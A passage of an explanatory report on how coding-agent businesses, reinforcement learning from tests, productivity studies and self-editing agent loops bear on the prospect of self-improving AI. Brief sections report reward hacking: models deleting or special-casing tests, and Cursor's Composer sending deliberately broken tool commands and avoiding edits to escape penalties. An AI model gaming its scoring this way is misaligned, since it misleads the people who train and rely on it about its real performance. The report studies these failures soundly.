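Pay-per-use pricing gives Anthropic a direct financial reason to build agents that can work for longer without help. A programmer on a flat subscription pays the same whether the agent works for a minute or an hour, but under pay-per-use, an agent that can handle an hour-long task brings in more money than one that stops after a minute. By September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, so much of its growth came from existing customers handing over more work.

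### Why tests make code good training material

An AI laboratory needs money for chips, but it also needs something to train its models on. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Scoring is usually the hard part. A lawyer takes an hour to read a contract carefully enough to judge it, whereas a computer can judge a bug fix by running the program's tests, often in seconds, and can score thousands of attempts at once.

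Suppose a model makes ten attempts at fixing the same bug and three pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.3. A common method subtracts this average from each score, so each passing attempt gets a reward of 0.7 and each failing attempt gets −0.3. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts a little more likely and those in the failing attempts a little less likely. Because no person has to show the model the right answer, it can find solutions that its trainers would not have thought of.

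Open-source projects also provide a large supply of such tasks. A project's public history contains thousands of bug fixes, many with a new test. A laboratory can restore the program to its state before a fix, give the model the bug report, and run the test to check the model's solution. It can also create tasks automatically by making small changes to a working program until a test fails.

Comparing each score with the average also limits what the model can learn from old tasks. If all ten attempts pass or all ten fail, every score equals the average and every reward is zero, so the model learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves. As it improves, the laboratory has to find harder tasks, but a project that would take a skilled programmer two months seldom comes with tests that cover everything the software should do.

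Tests can also reward the wrong thing. A model told to make a test pass might delete the test, or write a program that recognises the test's input and prints the expected answer. Trainers can keep some tests hidden to catch this, but they cannot easily test whether code is pleasant to read or will be easy to change later. Programmers notice these qualities when they use the tool, so their reactions are valuable.

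### What programmers' choices teach

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has published unusually clear accounts of how it learns from users. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the tab key. The 2025 post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* explains how to train such a model to show nothing when it has no useful suggestion. In its worked example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

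The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had to dismiss far fewer. This made the tool less annoying, which customers will pay for, but these figures are little evidence that it could do anything new.

In October 2025 Cursor released Composer, its own model for running a coding agent. Cursor trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using the same tools the agent has in the product. The 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes how Cursor later added training on live feedback. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, checks the result against its own tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

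Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. Cursor discarded examples in which the model sent a badly formed command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to send broken commands when it was likely to fail, which avoided losing points. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring could not penalise code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed both habits and changed the rewards.

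A five-hour cycle is very short by the standards of Yudkowsky's compiler argument, but the argument also depends on how much each version contributes to improving the next. Each version of Composer gets better at satisfying programmers, yet it contributes little to the next round's gain because people design the reward, choose the data and improve the training method. People also spotted the broken commands.

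Usage data also come with restrictions. By default, Anthropic and OpenAI do not train on what business customers send through their APIs, since few companies want their private code in someone else's model. Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so its main source of income supplies the least training data. This makes automatic tests more important to the company, along with the work of its own employees, which it can use freely.

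### What each kind of firm can change

| Kind of firm | Weights | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory that sells tools (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Yes, from the first stage of training | Yes |
| Toolmaker that trains its own models (Cursor before its sale) | Its own models only, not those it rents | Yes |
| Software firm that buys access | No | No, apart from settings and written instructions |

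A frontier laboratory can improve both its coding tool and the model behind it. If its coding agent keeps losing track of long tasks, the engineers can give it better notes to work from, and the researchers can train the next model on longer tasks. A toolmaker can do the same with its own models, but if it uses another company's model, it has to wait for that company to improve the weights.

An ordinary firm that writes software, such as a bank with 500 programmers, can change neither. It may build its banking systems faster, but better banking systems do not improve the coding agent. The firm contributes to the loop only through its fees and whatever data it agrees to share. Most firms that use coding agents are of this kind, so widespread use of the tools does not mean that many firms are on a path to seed AI.

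Such firms also depend heavily on their suppliers. Jan Karstens, an executive at the automation company Avantra, recalled in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) that Anthropic received an order in the summer to block foreign nationals from its top models and could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. In a poll of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut down the next day. Executives may exaggerate, and Zapier benefits from the worry, but a firm that depends this much on a supplier has little say over how its tools develop.

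### Cursor's dispute with OpenAI

Cursor rented models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sold competing coding agents. In mid-August 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI laboratory xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, proposing a cutoff of 12 November and refusing to supply any new models before then. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

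The cutoff planned for 12 November never happened. OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French account of the dispute. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. Grok Build kept OpenAI's models and gained the whole GPT-6 family, including the more capable Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal has stronger protections covering SpaceX's use of the models and their output. The companies did not publish the price or the details of those protections.

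OpenAI did not explain its change of mind. TechCrunch, as reported by Clubic, speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its share listing and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI data-centre capacity. If so, each side depended on the other. Suppliers can also depend on their biggest customers. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

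A small toolmaker could not count on the same outcome. SpaceX could bargain with a popular product, its own models and its data centres. A start-up with a good scaffold and only one supplier would have spent those three months looking for another model, with no guarantee that its agent would work as well on it. Changing models can mean rewriting instructions and tools that engineers had adjusted to the old one.

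The clause about what the models produce may matter most for how improvements spread. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, though it also earns an unknown amount from the developers who do it. A laboratory that sells access to its best model can therefore help its rivals catch up. Contract terms can slow this, but they are hard to enforce because a customer only has to save the answers.

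### Open-weight models as a way in

A firm that does not want to rent a model can start from an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights for others to download, run and train further. Before the sale, Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's announcement did not mention Kimi, and the company confirmed using it only after a developer found the name in the product's data traffic. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

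Building on a downloaded model appeals to a toolmaker because somebody else has already paid for the first and broadest stage of training. The toolmaker can spend its money on training by reward on programming tasks, where its usage data give it an advantage. A supplier also cannot switch off weights that the toolmaker has already downloaded. If OpenAI had cut Cursor off in November, customers would have lost some of their favourite models, but Composer would have kept running.

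A toolmaker that builds on an open model still depends on other companies. It has to rent or buy chips, and it needs someone else to publish the next base model. Moonshot could keep a future Kimi private or release it under a licence that commercial users can't accept. The strongest closed models have also generally been ahead of the open ones, so customers with hard tasks may insist on having both. Open weights let a medium-sized firm change a model's weights and run much of the loop, but the firm would have to do far more to build the whole successor itself.

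### Do customers pay for self-improvement?

Nothing so far shows that customers want a seed AI. The bank with 500 programmers wants code that works, a predictable bill and an agent that does not delete its database. It has no use for an agent's ability to design experiments on neural networks. Laboratories respond to such customers. Anthropic promoted the models it released on 9 November 2026 for their cost and speed, and OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them further.

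Commercial customers and AI researchers want some of the same improvements in programming tools. An agent that works for hours without losing track is useful to both a bank and an AI researcher. Lower running costs also help both, since a model that costs a tenth as much lets a laboratory run ten agents on its own experiments for the price of one. But a bank will not pay for good judgement about experiments, so ordinary sales give a laboratory little reason to train models for it.

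A laboratory also has its own reason to build a research agent, because it is the best-placed customer for one. It can use a model months before anyone else, change the weights when the model falls short and train on its own staff's corrections. A better research method is also worth far more than a monthly fee to a company with billions of dollars of compute. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, priced at what customers pay, already exceeded its monthly staff costs for the first time in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026).

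That comparison makes the spending look larger than it is. Customer prices include a profit margin, so the use costs Anthropic less than that figure. The staff costs also leave out shares, which are a large part of pay at companies like Anthropic. The 250-fold growth measures how much employees used Claude, which could rise much faster than what they achieved with it. Still, the company was so short of compute in the third quarter that it paid extra to get more at short notice. Chips that its own staff use cannot serve paying customers, so heavy internal use during the shortage suggests that its managers think the work is worth more than the lost sales.

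Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that because each Claude helps to build the next, the gains from compute used internally compound, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". A company selling shares has a strong incentive to claim this, and Anthropic gave no rate that anyone could check. Two months before the share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the industry must slow down the improvement of AI models, and the prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Selling programming tools gives a laboratory the money, the data and a motive to automate its own research, but its managers still decide how quickly to do it.

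## How much the tools speed up ordinary software work

The second claim on the path to seed AI is that better tools speed up software work as a whole. Programmers can pay for a tool and enjoy using it, yet finish little more software than before. Researchers have tested the claim with randomised trials and with records from companies and code-sharing sites. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to an eightfold increase in lines of code, mostly because the studies measured different things and covered different generations of tools.

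### The early trials

The largest early trials tested GitHub Copilot when it only suggested completions for the code a programmer was typing. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random group of its developers the tool before the others, and those with access completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. Microsoft owns GitHub and employed two of the researchers.

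Google ran a smaller trial in the summer of 2024, timing 96 of its engineers on one complex task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, also with a wide margin of error.

A count of completed tasks can rise because programmers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, designed a trial to avoid this problem. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which 16 developers described each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. The 246 tasks took two hours on average and came from large open-source projects that the developers had worked on for about five years. When they could use AI, they mostly chose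 Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine-learning specialists had forecast 38%.

The slowdown may not apply to many programmers. These developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help. The more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect the developers believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect, because many claims about AI and productivity rely on self-reports.

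### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now appeared to cut the original group's time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero. METR thought AI was probably helping more than in early 2025, but called the data "very weak evidence" of how much more.

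The trouble was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts four of them to 20 minutes but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves a third of the total time, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the results will show no saving.

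METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some of them worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not tell how long a task had taken. METR therefore began to redesign the study. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but then the developers keenest on AI would be even more likely to stay away.

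METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how AI changed the speed of their work and its value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but gain little because the dashboard was hardly worth building. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

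Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents each claimed, on at least two questions, that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The gains that Anthropic's staff report in the company's own surveys are open to the same doubt.

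### A company that set out to double its output

Company records don't rely on people's memory, but they have other problems. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the main version. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and set no limits on their use.

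*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate, from this comparison, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

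The extra pull requests do not seem to come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But bug fixes increased more than new features did, and the researchers could not tell how many of the fixes repaired faults in code that AI had just written. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI tools slowed work on mature projects.

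Reviewers could not keep up with the number of changes. If a team writes ten changes a day and can review twelve, doubling the writing adds only two merged changes a day and leaves eight more waiting for review. At this company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. Managers sent much of the excess to AI reviewers, which went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, much as Tyler had forecast in 2008, and the share a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

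He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. It fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests the company did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change, did not increase as a share of pull requests. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence about whether code that works today will be hard to change in three years.

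Automated testing can hold up work as well. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites CircleCI's figures on 28 million runs of the automated testing service it sells. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team got 7% less work into the main version of its software, and the success rate fell to 70.8%, its lowest in five years. CircleCI profits when customers worry about testing, and its figures alone do not show that AI caused the change.

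### From lines of code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gain through to the app stores. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools without the researchers knowing. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, first for autocomplete and then for interactive agents, which edit and test code while the programmer watches.

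| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | +10% | +20% |

Agents that work unattended add another 34% to commits. The paper's headline figures for all three kinds of tool combined are about 180% more commits and 30% more releases.

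The gain shrinks because each row of the table needs work that the row above does not. Lines of code are the weakest measure of progress, since an agent can produce a thousand in minutes and tends to write more than necessary. For a commit, somebody has to pick out the changes that belong together. A pull request has to make sense to a reviewer, and before a release somebody has to decide that the whole program is ready for its users. When people do those jobs at their old pace, the extra code has to wait for them.

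These figures may be too low or too high. A release with five new features counts the same as one with a single bug fix, so the 30% may understate how much software reached users. It also excludes unattended agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. But people may adopt new tools just as they enter a busy period, which would inflate the figures. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software, then made 23% more commits. Even if busy periods caused that whole increase, they would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

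The number of new programs in the app stores has risen faster than their use. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser also more than doubled, and a long decline in new apps on Google's Android store stopped. Demirer and colleagues added up the downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, using ratings instead for Apple. The totals stayed flat or fell. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

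The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves, such as a bank's new payments system, because it never appears in an app store.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the general point about computers in 1967. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole goes S times as fast, where

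S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

The overall speedup, S, is the time a job used to take divided by the time it takes now. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The other work still takes 0.7 of the old total and the writing now takes 0.03, so the whole job takes 0.73 of the old time and goes 1.37 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the job would still take 0.7 of the old time, so S can never exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

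Transformer's *AI coding tools are quietly reshaping software development* reported in early 2025 that the consulting firm Bain had found that developers became about 30% more efficient at coding. Coding took only half their time, so their overall efficiency rose by 10–15%. Amdahl's law gives 13% when half the work (p = 0.5) is done 1.3 times as fast (s = 1.3).

Demirer and colleagues used a more general formula for the passage from one row of their table to the next. If output in one row is multiplied by A, output in the next row is multiplied by

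G = (θA^ρ + (1 − θ))^(1/ρ).

Here θ is how much the next stage depends on what the previous one delivers, and ρ reflects how well extra material can substitute for human effort at that stage. A more negative ρ means it substitutes less well. When ρ = −1, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. The autocomplete results fitted best with θ at about 0.75 and ρ at −3.

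With those values, if code were free and unlimited but people did everything else as before, files could increase by at most 59%. Applying the formula again for each later row gives at most 32% for commits and 9% for releases. Autocomplete's measured gain in releases was 10%, about as high as the formula allows, so a better autocomplete would have added almost nothing. The authors call their model highly stylised, and it assumes that programmers don't move the hours they save to the later stages. But the model helps to explain why interactive agents, at 20%, exceeded this limit. They also do some of the later work, such as summarising changes for a reviewer.

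### When AI also tests and reviews

Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up according to how much of the work AI doesn't accelerate, so the limit rises as people hand over more tasks. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours: three to write, two to test, two to review, and three to decide what to build and agree it with colleagues. If AI makes only the writing ten times as fast, the feature takes 7.3 hours, a speed-up of 1.37. If it also makes testing and review ten times as fast, the feature takes 3.7 hours, a speed-up of 2.7. The maximum possible speed-up, however fast AI does its share, rises from 1.43 to 3.3. Deciding what to build then takes up four-fifths of the time, so further progress depends on how much of that people hand over.

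This arithmetic holds only if the machine's checks are as good as the ones they replace. Suppose dropping human review lets a serious fault through in one more feature out of every ten, and each fault takes five hours to repair. That adds an average of half an hour per feature and reduces the speed-up from 2.7 to 2.4. If each fault took 50 hours to repair, the average feature would take 8.7 hours and nearly all of the gain would be lost.

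Passing automatic tests is not enough to show that a code change is good. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 experiment with changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug fixes. All the changes had passed the tests, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

Companies disagree about how much human code review to keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers' experience with code review, describes a dispute between those who see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and those who want a person accountable at every step. It quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid human review of code. It also warns that reviewers who face too many changes get tired and start to skim or skip reviews. Human review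 may then be worth less than it appears, which weakens the case for keeping it in that form.

### What this means for the path to seed AI

The second claim looks true in a modest form. With the agents of late 2025 and early 2026, ordinary programmers seem to have finished more software, perhaps a third to a half more in favourable conditions. The company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited access to AI, many new projects and a strong push from management, and they regard its results as an upper bound for the industry at the time. These studies give no evidence that a team writing code several times as fast also finishes products several times as fast.

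The two field studies point to different reasons why the gain grew. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose as developers gained experience with AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among the first people to adopt Claude Code declined and leveled off during 2025, then jumped after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, so they credited better models. The second explanation matters more for seed AI, because practice usually brings diminishing returns, while a gain from the model can grow with each new version. The evidence cannot yet separate the two explanations. At the company He and colleagues studied, model releases coincided with a steep rise in use, and when they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it showed as large an effect as the real ones.

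All of this evidence comes from outside the frontier laboratories, and it is already dated. The company's records end in April 2026, and the developers on GitHub had adopted their tools by December 2025. The laboratories' engineers have early access to new models, so they may have been months ahead of anyone in these studies. They should also have an advantage over app developers when they build tools for their own researchers, because those tools don't have to attract strangers in a crowded store. The flat download figures are therefore weak evidence about the value of such tools.

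A hidden mistake in a training program can waste weeks of compute, so AI laboratories have a stronger reason than most firms to keep people checking the code. Human checking reduces how much the tools can speed up the work, but laboratories have reason to accept that until they trust machines to do the checking.

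## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent's scaffold is an ordinary program, so engineers can give the agent its own source code to improve, like any other code. An agent used this way is a self-editing program, which fits the narrowest definition of seed AI. Researchers have built such agents since 2023, and in July 2026 a company that sells a programming tool published the results of using the tool to rewrite a simpler version of itself. The rewritten agents score better on tests. It is harder to find out whether they also become better at improving themselves, which the self-compiling compiler never did.

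*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that people who work on software agents now use "recursive self-improvement" for any loop that improves something outside the model while the model stays frozen. The term can mislead, because such a loop can run for weeks without any version being better than the last at producing improvements.

### Propose, test and keep

Nearly all of these systems follow the same steps.

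1. Run the agent on a set of test tasks and record its score.
2. Show a language model the agent's code and the record of its failures, and ask for a change to the code.
3. Run the changed agent on the test tasks.
4. Keep the change if the score rises, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat, starting from the best version so far.

Suppose an agent solves 22 of 50 tasks and often fails because it opens whole files and loses track of the part it needs. The agent's underlying model proposes adding a tool that shows only chosen lines of a file. The new version solves 26 tasks, so it replaces the old one, and the next proposal builds on it.

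EURISKO chose its changes almost blindly. A language model is trained on a vast number of published programs and can often use a failed attempt to pick a promising next change. This gives it some of the insight that Yudkowsky found missing in EURISKO, at least when it is changing the scaffold. It lacks that insight into its own weights, which it cannot interpret any better than people can.

Chance can produce large false gains in the loop. Suppose the agent solves half of all tasks on average and a model proposes 80 changes that make no difference. On a test of 50 tasks, scores typically vary by about 7 percentage points through chance, so the luckiest of the 80 versions would score about 67%. A loop that kept it would record a gain of 17 points even though the agent had not improved. Researchers can reduce this error with longer tests and measure what remains by trying the final agent on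 tasks not used to choose it.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a self-improving program named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that it can expect to do better with the rewrite than without it. The same rule applies to rewriting the code that searches for proofs.

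Nobody has built a modern AI that proves a change to its own code will help before making it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a new tool for running tests, which can confuse a coding agent in one set-up even though it seems obviously useful and works well in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would have to work out from the model's billions of weights how the model will react to it.

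Later systems therefore replace the proof with a test. This gives a weaker guarantee, because a test score covers only the tasks in the test, while a proof holds wherever its assumptions do. A test also measures only an agent's current performance, so a change that made the agent slightly worse at fixing bugs but much easier to improve would fail, although the Gödel machine could accept it.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

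In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program they called an improver. It took a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 for several better versions, and returned the best. They then ran the improver on its own source code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a test problem. GPT-4's weights stayed the same throughout.

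In the test problem, a hidden rule labels rows of ten binary digits according to whether certain digits add up to an odd or even number. Some of the labels are wrong, and the solution has to predict the labels of new rows. The first improver scored about 61%, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds. The researchers then tested one of the better improvers, from the fourth round of a run, on five other kinds of problem, and it beat the original on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a logic puzzle. The smallest gain was from 20.6% to 22.1%, on a problem of assigning facilities to places.

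With weaker models, the loop made performance worse. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the average score fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. A damaged improver is worse at writing its successor, so errors can build up just as gains can. A somewhat better model turned this decline into growth, which is the kind of small threshold Yudkowsky had in mind. But even the better model produced only a modest gain over a few rounds, with no sign of an intelligence explosion.

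The final improver was better at improving solutions to other problems, but it may not have been better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues measured only the first ability and warned that one can improve without the other. They also doubted that their scaffolds were better than those experts built by hand, and said the work was "not full recursive self-improvement" because the model never changed.

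### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the loop to a working coding agent. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI began with a deliberately simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, an agent read records of its own failures, chose a feature to add and wrote it into its own code. The new agent then attempted ten coding tasks, followed by fifty more if it could still edit code, and a total of 200 if it was among the best.

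Unlike the basic loop, the system also archives agents that score worse than their parents, as long as they still work. Any agent in the archive can be the parent of the next one, though high scorers with few offspring are the most likely to be chosen. Keeping weaker agents helps because some useful changes raise scores only in later versions. The score fell in rounds 4 and 56 on the way to the best agent, and each time a later version beat all earlier ones.

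Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug fixes that METR also used. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the loop, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The gain was therefore about a third smaller when the test included tasks that had not been used to select the agent.

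The best changes were sensible and familiar. The agent learned to view files by line number, replace specific text instead of rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but worse than the best closed-source agents.

Zhang and colleagues held the language model and the rule for choosing parents fixed. To test whether self-improvement helped, they had the original agent write every change, even as the agents it wrote got better. The gains tapered off early. The technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) reports in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* that this version reached 39%, compared with 50% when the improved agents did the rewriting. If both agents faced all 200 tasks, that 11-point difference is about twice what chance would typically produce.

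This is the best evidence in these experiments that later versions became better at improving, but the effect may happen only once. An agent with a clumsy editing tool botches many changes to its own code, so a better tool helps with every later change. The improved agent may not find a second tool that helps as much. To show that gains compound, the researchers would have to replace the frozen agent with successively later ones and find that each got further than the last in the same number of rounds.

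The design also assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is better at rewriting itself. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this assumption often fails, so they judge an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 45% of tasks but its descendants average 43%, while another solves 40% and its descendants average 50%. The original system would tend to build on the first agent, and theirs on the second.

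Other variants change how much of the system an agent can rewrite. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and the slightly older Gödel Agent, which can also rewrite the procedure they use to change themselves. Live-SWE-Agent, which appears in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), builds new tools for itself while working on a bug, without a separate period of self-improvement. These designs are closer to Yudkowsky's description of seed AI than the original Darwin Gödel Machine was. But an agent that can edit its own improvement procedure won't necessarily get better at improving itself, and someone still has to measure whether it does.

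### AIDE²: a commercial tool rewrites a research agent

Weco sells a tool that runs the propose-test-keep loop on a customer's code, as long as the customer can express "better" as a number. It is a small company that raised $8 million in its 2025 seed round, according to AI Engineer. Its experiment comes as close as any public one to the scenario this report examines, in which a commercial product improves the next version of itself.

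*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves pieces of code, such as programs that train a model or solve a scheduling puzzle. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The outer agent was Weco's commercial product, which the company's staff had developed over two years. The inner agent began as a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco agent.

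Each version of the inner agent had the same budget per task for using its model and running its programs, so a higher score had to come from spending the money better. The inner agent could see one set of scores while it worked, but the outer loop used a separate, hidden set to decide whether to keep the new version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the changes, and the inner agent used a cheaper Google model, Gemini 3 Flash.

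The run lasted eight days without human intervention. The system kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own product. Two repeat runs kept two and four rewrites. The company then tested the agents on four sets of tasks that it had not used to select them. Higher scores are better in each row.

| Test | Starting agent | Round 47 | Round 85 (final) | Weco's product |
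|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming-contest puzzles (rating) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Machine-learning research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| A weather-forecasting program (gain in skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The final agent clearly beat the product on the programming puzzles. Its small leads on machine-learning contests and research code could be due to chance, and the weather result comes from only three runs of a single task. But the agent improved on its own starting version in all four areas, so the loop did more than memorise its test tasks.

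The rewritten agent uses a rule published in 2002 to divide its attempts among five styles of solution, and every fifth step it tries a different style on its best solution so far. It also sends the model short summaries instead of the full search history that the starting agent sent, which made a typical request 7 to 50 times shorter. Another addition, a rule to guard against lucky scores, never affected which solution it picked. Srikanth and colleagues say they do not know which parts of the final agent account for its performance.

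When Weco first published the experiment on 14 July 2026, the headline claim was that eight days of machine work had beaten two years of human work, as Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reported. This comparison overstates the machine's achievement. The starting agent inherited its basic method from Weco's staff, and the agent doing the rewriting was the product they had spent two years building. The staff also had to build something customers could use, whereas Weco expects the new agent's complexity to make it hard to put into production.

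Weco ranks self-improving systems on four levels, which 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 sets out:

- At Level 0, the loop works, but people improve the agent faster.
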